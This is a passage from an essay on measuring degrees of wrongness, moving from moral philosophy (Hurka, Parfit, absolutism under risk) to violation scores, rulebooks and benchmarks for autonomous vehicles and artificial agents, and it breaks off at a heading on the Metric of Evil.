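Derek Parfit took a different view of killings near the line. Hurka reports that Parfit called killing one person only "slightly wrong" when the number saved is one short of what would make it permissible. That fits the gap view's score of 1, and Hurka takes it to imply that the killer should feel only slight guilt. An advantage of Parfit's verdict is that little depends on exactly where the line is. It would be strange if a doctor who had saved nineteen people could go from having done something half as serious as murder to having done nothing wrong because the right threshold turned out to be nineteen. But the victim was killed without justification, and slight guilt seems a poor response to that. The mixed view treats such a killing as a serious wrong, but it therefore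 implies a sudden jump in seriousness at the line.

Hurka concedes he has no decisive argument against applying the gap view to every duty. He calls that position defensible and admits his own is untidy. He also notes that people think about seriousness less often than about right and wrong, so their intuitions about it may count for less.

Choosing the weight is also difficult. Hurka suggests that Agamemnon's killing could be very seriously wrong, though not quite as seriously as if it had fulfilled no duty. But when two duties are equally strong, a weight of one half gives a score of only half *D*. The score stays close to *D* only if the weight is close to 1, which would make killing to save nineteen almost as serious as killing for nothing.

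The weight does not affect the order of wrongs that break the same duty. If a doctor is determined to kill one of two people, and one killing would save five others while the other would save two, the doctor should choose the one that saves five at any weight below 1. The weight can change the order of actions A and B, because the duties they break have different strengths. A scores 4 + 6*w* and B scores 5 + *w*, so A is the more serious wrong when the weight is above 0.2.

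### Duties that do not come in degrees

All these measures need duties that vary in strength. Kant's contradiction test and his rule against treating people merely as means do not provide them, since an action either passes or fails each one. Hurka, citing Calder's *Kant and Degrees of Wrongness* (2005), infers that all breaches of Kant's *perfect duties*, such as those not to make lying promises or commit suicide, are equally serious. If punishment should match the seriousness of the wrong, someone who makes a lying promise to have lunch then deserves the same punishment as a murderer, which for Kant was presumably death.

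A Kantian could try to grade how responsible people are instead of how wrong their actions are. Saunders (2019), in *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*, argues that this is also impossible, because Kant regards every action as either entirely free or entirely determined by natural causes. *Another Look at Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* argues that Kant's account of freedom and nature does leave room for degrees. But even if it does, degrees of responsibility don't explain why some wrongs are more serious than others. People would think a murder far more serious than a lie even if the murderer and the liar were both fully responsible.

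Another kind of theory allows for degrees only in simple cases. It builds exceptions into duties instead of weighing duties against each other. For example, there might be a duty not to kill an innocent person except to save at least twenty lives, and a duty to save up to nineteen people unless saving them would involve killing. These duties never conflict. Hurka reports that Henry Sidgwick thought a coherent deontology must take this form and that Alan Donagan defended it against Ross.

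Such a theory can treat the duty not to kill as stronger than the duty to keep promises, but it can't distinguish killing to save five from killing to save two. Because of its exception, the duty to save lives doesn't apply when saving them would require killing, so neither doctor fulfils any duty. In the formula, *F* is 0 for both, and the absolute-strength, gap and mixed views all give 20. Hurka counts this against the theory. A defender could measure how many lives a killing falls short of the exception, which would be fifteen in one case and eighteen in the other. That would distinguish the two cases, but it would also give moral weight to saving lives where the exception was meant to remove it.

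### Absolute prohibitions under risk

An absolute prohibition is one that no amount of good can outweigh. To represent it in the formula, we would have to make *D* infinite, so that subtracting any finite *F* would change nothing. An agent who knows all the facts can simply never break such a prohibition, but it is much less clear what to do when an action only *might* break it.

Smith and Jackson (2006) raised this problem with a case about skiers in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In the version Tarsney presents in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are heading down different paths on a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. The only way to save either group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The agent believes that one ought to kill a culpable attacker to defend others but must never kill an innocent threat.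 The skiers may be trying to kill people, or they may have no idea of the danger.

Suppose first that any chance of killing an innocent person is too much, because killing one is infinitely wrong. Even a one-in-a-million chance then has infinite expected wrongness, so shooting a skier who is almost certainly a murderer scores the same as shooting one who is certainly innocent. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost anything one does might break a forgotten promise, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid almost everything. Tarsney adds that if fulfilling an absolute duty has infinite positive value, and every option has some chance of fulfilling one and some chance of breaking one, the expected value of every option is undefined.

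If the prohibition instead applied only when the agent was certain of breaking it, it would almost never apply, because people are almost never certain of anything.

The remaining possibility is a threshold, such as a rule that the agent may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is no more than 10 per cent. Suppose each of the two skiers independently has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent. The agent may then shoot either skier alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91 × 0.91, or about 17 per cent, so the agent may not shoot both.

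Two actions can each be permissible but impermissible together without any paradox. Huemer describes a bomb that someone can defuse by cutting either of two wires, but that explodes if they cut both. Cutting one wire changes what happens when the other is cut, but shooting one skier doesn't change whether the other is innocent or whom he threatens. Huemer thinks that if each action is right whether or not one does the other, it must be right to do both.

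One solution is to apply the threshold to the total risk an agent takes, so that shooting one skier uses up most of the risk allowed. Huemer objects that the standard of proof in a criminal trial would then depend on who was on the jury. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might have to be 99 per cent sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury would need to be only 95 per cent sure. If the risks other people took counted too, the standard would rise with every trial until no court could convict anyone.

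Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch offered a better reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). According to Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), they hold that only individuals have claims against an agent. Each skier has a claim not to face too great a risk of a wrongful death, but the two skiers together are not a further person with a claim of their own. The agent may therefore shoot both. This also explains how a criminal justice system can be permissible even though it will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

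However, the idea has terrible consequences if applied strictly. Huemer imagines a soldier in a just war who can end the war with any of three tactics, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. No individual may face more than a 10 per cent risk of a wrongful death.

| Tactic | Risk to each possible victim | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
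| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The rule forbids only the shooting. Tenenbaum has a similar example, in which driving to a shop would release a virus almost certain to kill one person, although each individual's risk is only about one in seven billion. It is wrong to kill a stranger for a shopping trip, even when the risk is spread evenly across everyone.

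A more traditional reply limits the absolute prohibition to *intended* harm, assuming that people at least know their own intentions. This might help with the case of a pilot who bombs a military target and foresees some civilian deaths, but not with the skiers, because the agent intends to shoot them and is unsure only whether they are innocent.

#### A threshold with a reason behind it

Thresholds also seem arbitrary, since it's hard to see why a 28 per cent risk should be forbidden if a 27 per cent risk is not. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from the principle of *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. It is hard to imagine a good reason for choosing a dominated option.

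In his example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is an absolute duty. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Suppose the chance of a promise is exactly one half:

| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 50% |
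| Enjoying the game without having promised | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach each level, and more likely to reach some, so it dominates. If the chance of a promise were 49 per cent, going to the game would have a 51 per cent chance of reaching the third level and painting 49 per cent, so neither option would dominate. The threshold is therefore one half. The argument uses only the order of the outcomes, so an absolutist can accept it without cardinal degrees of wrongness.

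But the same threshold applies to white lies and to killing. A judge could ignore the prohibition on punishing the innocent even if there was a 49 per cent chance that the defendant was innocent. Tarsney replies that dominance sets only a minimum requirement and that absolutists may add stricter principles. He admits that it is natural to want caution to depend on both the probability and the seriousness of a breach, and that this pushes absolutists towards multiplying the two.

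Tarsney solves the problem of the two shots by judging each choice separately. If shooting each skier is permissible, then so is shooting both, because the moral status of the pair comes from that of each shot. This holds even if the agent is such a good shot that one bullet could hit both skiers, since there are still two choices to make. Tarsney concedes that the solution works badly if the agent can only shoot both skiers or neither. The agent then has a single choice, with a risk above the threshold, and must let twenty people die. Killing both skiers with the same bullet would have been permissible if the agent could also have shot them separately.

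He thinks absolutists will have to accept something of this kind, because of an argument that moves in small steps from an acceptable risk to a certain killing:

1. An agent may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. A thousand agents may each take such a risk independently, although it is then almost certain that at least one innocent person will die.
3. One agent may take all thousand risks over a lifetime.
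4. The agent may take them all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. The agent may use a master button that does the same as the thousand.
6. The agent may press the master button when it is the only button there is.
7. The agent may press it even if exactly ten innocent people are certain to die.
8. The agent may press it even after learning their names.

At the end of the sequence, the agent knowingly kills ten innocent people to save ten thousand, which absolutism forbids. Tarsney thinks the least bad place for an absolutist to stop is the sixth step, where a thousand choices become one. That is consistent with his treatment of the skiers, but it means that whether the same deaths are permissible depends on how many buttons the machine has.

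#### Rules about what one knowingly does

Tenenbaum rejects the assumption that deontologists should multiply probabilities by degrees of wrongness. On his view, moral rules govern intentional actions, and people can usually do something intentionally only if they know they can do it. Risk therefore changes which actions are available, not just how likely an action is to turn out badly. Someone who has forgotten what he promised his wife can't intentionally keep that promise. He can buy yogurt in case he promised to, but that is a different action, and other rules apply to it.

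A rule about killing could then permit an agent to kill someone only if the agent *knows* that the person is a culpable attacker. An agent who knows this about each of two attackers may shoot both, without adding up any probabilities. If the agent doesn't know that the skiers are culpable attackers, the rule forbids shooting either of them, however probable their guilt. Separate rules, such as one against endangering people except to secure a very significant good, would cover lesser risks. Tenenbaum argues that endangering someone is more than exposing them to a certain probability of harm. A terrible marksman who fires at someone for fun endangers that person, even if driving them home would be more likely to kill them.

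Repeated actions still pose a problem. A soldier may know that each person he shoots is a culpable attacker, but also know that in a long war he will probably shoot someone who isn't. Each shot seems permissible, but going to war seems to mean killing people without knowing that they are all culpable. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of actions can be impermissible even if each action in it is permissible, because committing to the whole series is a different action. His example is an office worker whose dog could harm an allergic colleague only if they all got stuck in a lift together. Bringing the dog to work may be a trivial risk, but the risk is no longer trivial if the worker becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day.

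This is the most thorough of the absolutist replies, since it explains why the threshold view went wrong instead of adjusting it. It is also the least useful as a measure, because without a scale that combines probability and seriousness, the agent can tell which rule applies to a risky action but not, in general, how much worse one forbidden risk is than another.

#### Limited and finite weights

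Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, consider a different way to keep some absolute priorities, such as the priority of saving a life over preventing any number of minor ailments. One can limit the total value of preventing the ailments instead of giving lives infinite value. For example, if a life is worth 100 and no number of headaches can add up to more than 1, saving the life always comes first, but preventing enough headaches can justify a risk to life of less than 1 per cent. This approach is harder to apply to the skiers, because there the prohibition is weighed against other people's lives, and it is hard to believe that the total value of saving lives has a limit.

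Huemer recommends giving every duty a finite weight and multiplying it by the probability of a breach. If killing an innocent person counts as much as losing twenty lives, shooting a skier with a 9 per cent chance of being innocent counts as much as losing 1.8 lives, and it saves ten. Shooting two such skiers counts as much as losing 3.6 lives and saves twenty, so the two shots are permissible together as well as separately. Shooting a skier who is certainly innocent counts as much as losing twenty lives and saves only ten, so it remains wrong. Tarsney objects that this approach gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. It does give up absolutism, because if an avalanche threatened more than twenty people, it would be permissible to shoot a skier known to be innocent.

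## Scores for breaking stated rules

Huemer's finite weights resemble a method that many engineers use for artificial agents. But a weight only expresses how important a rule is. A machine also needs to calculate, from what it senses or predicts, how badly an action would break the rule. A *violation score* measures this as a number, which is zero when the agent keeps the rule.

A hypothetical self-driving car must stay at least 1.5 metres from pedestrians. On Monday it passes twenty pedestrians, four of them at 1.4 metres. On Tuesday it passes five, one of them at 0.2 metres. On both days, it stays at least 1.5 metres from all the others.

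| Measure | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches | 4 | 1 |
| Breaches per pedestrian passed | 20% | 20% |
| Metres too close, added up | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Monday is worse by the number of breaches, the two days are equal by the rate of breaches, and Tuesday is worse by their size. Most people would worry far more about Tuesday, when the car nearly hit someone.

### From counting breaches to measuring them

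In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) count how many times an agent breaks a norm. Their simulated rescue vehicle collects injured people from a grid and breaks a norm whenever it enters a hazard zone. A count works well if the breaches are much alike, but it also grows with the amount of work an agent does. A car that drives ten times as far may well have more breaches even if it drives more carefully.

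In *Decisional value scores*, Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024) propose four scores. The individual score grades one decision, the total adds up the grades, the ratio is the share of decisions that meet a standard, and the average is the mean grade. The ratio needs only a pass or fail for each decision, while the other three can also use grades in between. The total is useful for comparing the overall effect of two systems. The ratio and average divide by the number of decisions, so they are useful for comparing how well two systems typically decide.

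The breach rate depends on what counts as one decision. If the car makes one decision for each pedestrian it passes, its breach rate on Tuesday is 20 per cent. But if each steering adjustment counts as a decision, and the car makes ten adjustments a second, it makes 3,000 decisions on a five-minute trip. If it is too close to a pedestrian for one second, only ten of those decisions, about 0.3 per cent, coincide with the breach. Waters and colleagues accept that no single way of counting will suit every purpose. They conclude that comparing two systems is unlikely to be meaningful unless evaluators count both systems' decisions in the same way.

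Measuring the size of each breach matters most when a breach is unavoidable. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a method that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. One example is a speed limit of 45 km/h. The crudest score is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't. A second is the time the car spends above the limit, and a third multiplies that time by how far the car's highest speed exceeds the limit.

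The crudest score gives a car that has to break the speed limit no reason to exceed it by less. This is the gentle murder problem again, since an agent that is going to break a rule still needs to know which breach is least bad. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will at least slow down.

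Their third score is flawed because it multiplies the whole duration of a breach by the size of the breach at its worst moment. Suppose the distance rule requires 1.5 metres, and two cars each spend ten seconds too close to a queue at a bus stop. The first stays at 1.4 metres for nine seconds and comes within 0.5 metres for one. The second stays at 0.7 metres throughout. Multiplying the duration by the largest encroachment gives 10 × 1.0 = 10 for the first car and 10 × 0.8 = 8 for the second. Adding up the encroachment second by second gives 1.9 and 8. The first car did worse if the closest approach matters most, but the second did far worse if total exposure does.

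*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) separates these choices by defining three scores, each between 0 and 1. For the distance rule, the first would cover one pedestrian at one moment, the second one pedestrian over the whole trip, and the third all the pedestrians. A designer must still choose how to calculate each score from the previous one. Taking the worst moment would preserve Tuesday's near miss, while averaging over the whole trip would leave it with almost no effect on the score.

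### A signed value for each norm

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, offer a general formula for breaches of several norms at once. Each norm *i* has a satisfaction value φᵢ, which is negative if the agent breaks the norm and zero or positive if the agent keeps it. For the distance rule, φ could be the distance to the pedestrian minus 1.5 metres. The total violation is:

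Ψ = α₁ max(0, −φ₁) + α₂ max(0, −φ₂) + … + αₘ max(0, −φₘ)

Here αᵢ is the weight of norm *i*, and max(0, −φᵢ) makes a negative φᵢ positive and sets any other value to zero. With a weight of 1, a car 1.4 metres from a pedestrian scores 0.1 and a car 0.2 metres away scores 1.3. A car five metres away scores 0, because extra distance doesn't take the score below zero.

Removing the credit matters because credit for following one norm can hide a violation of another. Batzorig and colleagues also define a "conscience score", which adds up all the weighted satisfaction values, including the positive ones. If each pedestrian has a separate norm, a car that passes one at five metres and another at 0.2 metres scores 3.5 − 1.3 = 2.2, which looks like a good result. The violation formula gives 1.3, however far the car stays from the first pedestrian.

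The choice of φ also determines how breaches of the same norm compare with each other. In a simulation, Batzorig and colleagues subtract the square of the minimum distance from the square of the actual distance. If we do the same for the 1.5-metre rule, coming 20 centimetres too close scores 2.25 − 1.69 = 0.56, but closing the last 20 centimetres before contact adds only 0.04. Squaring doesn't change which distances break the rule, but it makes the score rise most slowly near contact, where the danger is greatest.

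The weights must also convert units. If we measure distance in centimetres instead of metres, the distance score becomes a hundred times larger, and we have to divide its weight by a hundred to keep the same balance with a speed norm. We therefore can't judge how important a norm is from its weight until we know the units.

In the framework, a filter corrects the action that the agent's ordinary controller proposes. It minimises the squared size of the correction plus a constant, η, times the violation. This restores acceptable behaviour only if η is large enough, although Batzorig and colleagues describe the filter as making only the correction needed to restore it. Suppose the controller would pass a pedestrian at 0.5 metres, and that φ is the distance minus 1.5 metres. With η = 1, the filter moves the car half a metre further away, which leaves it 1 metre from the pedestrian and still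 in breach. The car follows the rule only if η is at least 2.

The sum of violations over time, with later violations discounted, is called "mechanical guilt". With a discount factor of 0.99 per time step, a near miss counts for only about 37 per cent as much if it happens a hundred steps later. Discounting can make sense when planning a trip, but someone auditing the trip afterwards has no reason to treat the later near miss as less serious.

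In the simulation, four agents cross a shared space to reach their own goals and must keep a minimum distance from one another. Without the filter, agents were too close in 18.7 per cent of time steps. A filter that applied only each agent's individual norms lowered this rate only slightly, to 17.9 per cent. Adding norms for pairs of agents cut it to 3.1 per cent, and a further norm against collective deadlock cut it to 2.4 per cent. Accumulated guilt fell to 18 and then 13 per cent of its original level, and task completion fell from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent. Ranking the filters by the rate of breaches or by their accumulated size would therefore give the same order in this experiment. Batzorig and colleagues have not yet compared the filter with rival safety methods.

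### Adding up scores or ranking the rules

If every option breaks some rule, the designer has to decide how to combine the scores. A weighted sum is one method. Another is *lexicographic order*, in which a lower-priority rule counts only when the options tie on every higher one, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

Suppose the car must keep its distance from pedestrians and also stay in its lane. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives a car that strays at most one metre over the lane divider a score of 1 metre, and we can measure both rules in this way. The distance rule has a weight of 10 and the lane rule a weight of 1. In the lexicographic order, the distance rule comes first. The car faces a choice on each of two streets:

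| Street and option | Too close to a pedestrian | Over the lane line | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First street: stay in lane | 0.02 m | 0 | 0.2 |
| First street: cross the line | 0 | 1 m | 1 |
| Second street: stay in lane | 1 m | 0 | 10 |
| Second street: cross the line 25 times | 0 | 25 × 0.5 m | 12.5 |

The weighted sum ranks staying in lane above crossing the line on both streets, and the lexicographic order ranks them the other way round. On the first street, the lexicographic order moves the car a metre into the next lane to gain two centimetres of clearance. On the second, the weighted sum brings the car within half a metre of a person to avoid 25 small lane crossings, which might all be on an empty road.

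Any weight between 12.5 and 50 for the distance rule would give the more sensible answer in both cases. But whatever the weight, enough small breaches can outweigh a grave one. At a weight of 30, for example, just 61 lane crossings would do so. To prevent this, a designer would have to limit the total score for lane crossings, much as Hawthorne and his co-authors limit the total value of preventing headaches.

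A weighted sum can also let good results make up for breaches. In Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' formula for a "utilitarian" agent, picking up a victim adds 50 points and each unit of hazard exposure or time subtracts one, so a pickup can outweigh up to 49 units of exposure and delay. Their "deontic" agent replaces its next step whenever an alternative avoids a hazard zone, and doesn't pursue extra victims.

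#### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues call a set of scored rules with priorities between them a *rulebook*. One option is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it scores better. If the rules are ranked in a single list, this gives a lexicographic order. A rulebook can also leave the priority between two rules open.

In one example, a car meets an obstacle. It can stay in its lane and pass too close to the obstacle, or cross the lane boundary and keep its distance. It should stay in its lane if lane-keeping has priority over clearance, and cross the boundary if clearance has priority. If neither has priority, neither option is better, and the car's developer may choose. This is useful for regulators because they can set the priorities they are sure of and leave the rest open. A developer may also merge two rules of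 equal rank into a weighted sum, so one rulebook can use both priorities and weights.

Research on rulebooks remains active. *ScenicRules* (2026) puts rules into groups and adjusts the priorities between the groups to fit human preferences. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) apply priorities to planning and controlling a vehicle's movements. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) cites research on choosing weights that reproduce a lexicographic order.

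*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a threshold so that trivial differences on the top rule don't decide the outcome. The new score is max(0, *r* − γ), where *r* is the old score, or a measure of its risk, and γ is the threshold. If the distance rule has a threshold of 5 centimetres, passing at 1.48 metres scores zero, and the car can stay in its lane on the first street.

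The threshold moves the problem rather than removing it. Passing at 1.44 metres is 6 centimetres too close, so it leaves a score of 1 centimetre, which again takes priority over any breach of the lane rule. One might prefer to ignore any *difference* of less than 5 centimetres between two options, but that can produce a cycle:

| Option | Too close to a pedestrian | Over the lane line |
|---|---|---|
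| A | 0 cm | 3 m |
| B | 4 cm | 2 m |
| C | 8 cm | 1 m |

B beats A because the difference in distance is too small to count and B stays closer to its lane. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because a difference of 8 centimetres is large enough to count. Wongpiromsarn's version avoids such cycles by adjusting each score before comparing options.

#### Graded duties without fixed weights

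*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an older project in which a robot helps an elderly person. The robot grades each action on seven duties, from −2 (much violation) to 2 (much satisfaction). Unlike a violation score, these grades record how well an action fulfils a duty as well as how badly it breaks one. The project used neither fixed weights nor a fixed ranking.

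In one situation, the patient has refused medication after a reminder. The robot's options include notifying an overseer immediately and warning the patient that it will notify one. The two actions score the same except on respect for autonomy, where warning scores −1 and notifying scores −2. The robot therefore warns the patient first.

If we simply added up the grades, warning the patient, charging the battery and looking for another task would each get −1. The robot breaks such ties with a principle learned from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions. One clause favours an action that scores at least one degree better on preventing harm, provided it isn't too much worse on duties such as keeping commitments. Warning satisfies this clause when compared with either of the other two actions. The importance of each duty can therefore vary with the situation, as it does for Ross.

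### Facts, beliefs and risk

The car often can't predict how badly an action will break a rule, so Wongpiromsarn's formula lets a designer choose a different measure of risk for each rule. For the distance rule, the chosen measure might have to compare a plan that has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the rule and a 5 per cent chance of coming a metre too close with a plan that is certain to come 0.2 metres too close.

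| Measure of risk | Risky plan | Certain small breach |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Score that the car has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average over the worst tenth of cases | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Worst possible score | 1 | 0.2 |

The risky plan scores better on the first two measures, and the certain breach scores better on the last two. The second measure does not depend on how bad the rare outcome is, so the risky plan would still score zero if the 5 per cent chance were of hitting the pedestrian.

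Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, calculate two scores for each action. The *objective violation count* is the total weight of the norms that the action breaks, given the facts. The agent's beliefs have no probabilities attached, and the *subjective violation count* is the highest total the action could have in any situation those beliefs leave open.

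In the paper's example, an emergency vehicle approaches a car from behind. One norm, with a weight of 1, requires the car to move right to let it pass. Another, with a weight of 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car's beliefs don't establish whether a cyclist is there.

| Option | Objective count if there is a cyclist | Objective count if there is no cyclist | Subjective count |
|---|---|---|---|
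| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car takes a sure penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 2. If there is no cyclist, it has broken a norm it could have kept.

Minimising expected wrongness would give different advice. The expected wrongness of moving right is twice the probability of a cyclist, so the car should move right whenever that probability is below one half. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the open possibilities need not be equally likely, but this doesn't justify ignoring any probabilities the car does have. The worst-case rule gives a one-in-a-million chance of a cyclist as much weight as an even chance, unless the software treats such a small chance as ruled out. The advice then depends on the cutoff the software uses, which is much like the absolutist's problem of choosing a threshold.

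Engesser and Ciabattoni also show how to make the two counts agree by rewriting the norms to refer only to the agent's beliefs. The car must now move right only if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it can't rule one out. If the car's beliefs are accurate, both counts for staying put are zero.

However, the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car, and the counts agree only because the new norm no longer requires the car to let it pass. A car with sensors too poor to ever rule out a cyclist could block every ambulance and still get a perfect score. Chappell's objection to minimising wrongness applies here too, since an agent can avoid breaking such norms by becoming less capable.

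### A benchmark with ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well artificial agents learn to follow ranked norms. The benchmark has 98 scenarios, mostly versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. The norms form a single list in order of priority, called a morality chain. Each norm gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the agent fully complies.

The overall score is a weighted average of the scores for the norms. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. The weight of each higher norm is the sum of the weights of all the norms below it plus 1, all divided by β, the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer considers significant. If β is 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and three have weights of 20,200, 200 and 1.

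In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever diverts it so that it kills three, and pushing a bystander in front of it kills only the bystander. One norm prohibits harming someone directly by pushing them. The other is to minimise harm, and its score is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. The formula gives these overall scores:

| Action | Avoiding direct harm comes first | Minimising harm comes first |
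|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the priorities makes the push the best action instead of the worst. When avoiding direct harm comes first, two more deaths lower the score by only 0.002. An evaluator who saw a score of 0.995 would have little idea that five people had died and that the agent could have saved two of them by pulling the lever. With three norms, complete failure on the lowest-priority one would change the score by about 0.00005, which would not show in a score rounded to three decimal places.

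The weights imitate a lexicographic order only for differences that the designer counts as significant. An agent that pushes someone in one of every thousand runs, and otherwise pulls the lever, scores slightly higher than one that always does nothing. A strict lexicographic order would rank the agent that does nothing higher, because it never pushes anyone. Weighting is a sensible way to limit the influence of tiny differences in compliance with the top norm, but it makes the ranking depend on β.

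During training, the benchmark uses a related *moral cost*. Breaking a norm against a particular event, such as pushing someone, adds to this cost only the first time the agent does it in a run, although further deaths can still add to it under a separate norm on total harm. Counting only the first violation has the same weakness as the pass-or-fail speed limit.

Rosen and colleagues trained agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They compared a standard learner that ignored the moral cost, the same learner with the cost subtracted from its reward, and two learners designed to keep the cost below a limit, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. They also included an agent that acted at random. Four of the 14 combinations of scenario and chain they report show the range of results:

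| Scenario and top priority | Reward only | Cost subtracted | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard push case, avoiding direct harm | 0.520 | 0.889 | 0.764 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| Standard lever case, minimising harm | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.297 |
| More complex lever case, minimising harm | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Push, lever or self-sacrifice, avoiding direct harm | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.955 |

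Subtracting the cost from the reward gave the best result in all 14 combinations. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than the random agent in 13 of them, although it was designed to be safe. The random agent's score of 0.955 in the last row probably doesn't reflect good judgement. An agent that moves at random may seldom manage to push anyone, and because avoiding direct harm is at the top of the chain, that alone would earn a high score.

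The results for individual norms are more informative because they show differences that a single overall score would hide. When a chain included the agent's own safety, CPO and the learner with the cost subtracted protected people but did badly at protecting themselves. The reward-only learner did the opposite, as one might expect, since its reward included a penalty of 100 for being harmed. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that their chains can't represent a tragic dilemma such as Agamemnon's, because no two norms may have equal force.

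### Whether the rule was right

A violation score measures an action against a rule, so it can't show whether the rule was right. Suppose a rule requires cars to stay at least 1.5 metres from pedestrians. A car that passes a pedestrian at 1.5 metres and 80 km/h scores zero, while one that passes at 1.4 metres and 5 km/h breaks the rule even though it is less dangerous. Measuring the distance more precisely would not help, because the rule leaves out speed.

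Comparing a rule with what people do doesn't settle the matter either. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) reports that human drivers often depart from rules on safety distances and speed limits, and proposes using data on their behaviour to make self-driving cars more flexible. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a highway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80. A car that keeps to the limit scores zero for rule-breaking, but may increase the risk of an accident by driving so much more slowly than the traffic around it. The difference between the limit and the usual speed might show that the limit is too low, or that most drivers take too many risks.

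The priorities between rules can be wrong too. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. It will hit the obstacle if its rules put avoiding collisions for which it is at fault ahead of avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. Applied strictly, this ranking treats even a slight collision for which the car is at fault as worse than a collision that somebody else causes and that kills many people. A car that followed the ranking perfectly would get the best possible score, even if avoiding deaths should have come before avoiding liability.

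## Distance from judged cases and from an ethical ranking

When a rule may be wrong, one can instead measure an action against people's judgements about particular cases, or against a ranking of options that people accept as ethical. The result depends on how good those judgements are and how well a measure fitted to a few cases works for new ones.

### The Metric of Evil

The US Army funded a measure of this kind, the Metric of Evil, to help commanders compare military plans. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* (Reed and Jones, 2013) describes how researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, including Reed, developed it. They defined the evil of an action as the intentional or anticipatable harm it produces, including damage to infrastructure and breaches of law. The metric compares two actions and identifies the lesser evil, or rates them equally evil if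 their scores are close enough.

The user estimates 27 consequences of each action, such as the number of civilians killed, cultural buildings destroyed and treaties broken. For each consequence, the user gives a high and a low figure, a level of confidence, and a judgement about whether the harm is intended, merely anticipated or neither. The evil of an action is then:

*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ^*D* × *m*ᵢ^*F*

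Here *n*ᵢ is the amount of consequence *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, *m*ᵢ is a number for how intentional it is, and ^ means "to the power of". *D* is the "diminishment factor" and *F* the "evil power factor". The metric calculates a high and a low score for each action and merges them.

When *D* is below 1, each further harm of the same kind adds less than the one before. The table leaves out weights and intentions:

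| *D* | Score for one death | Score for 100 deaths | Added by the 101st death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 50.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 0.05 |

In one sentence of the draft they posted online, Reed and Jones claim the opposite, that a factor below 1 makes each further harm add more than the last. This must be a slip, because they go on to infer that whether a harm occurs matters much more than how much of it occurs. Their account of *F* also seems reversed. They write that a high value makes intended and foreseen harms similarly evil. But if *m* is 1 for an intended harm and 0.5 for a foreseen one, the foreseen harm counts half as much when *F* is 1 and only an eighth as much when *F* is 3, the value they report.

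#### Fitting the metric to experts

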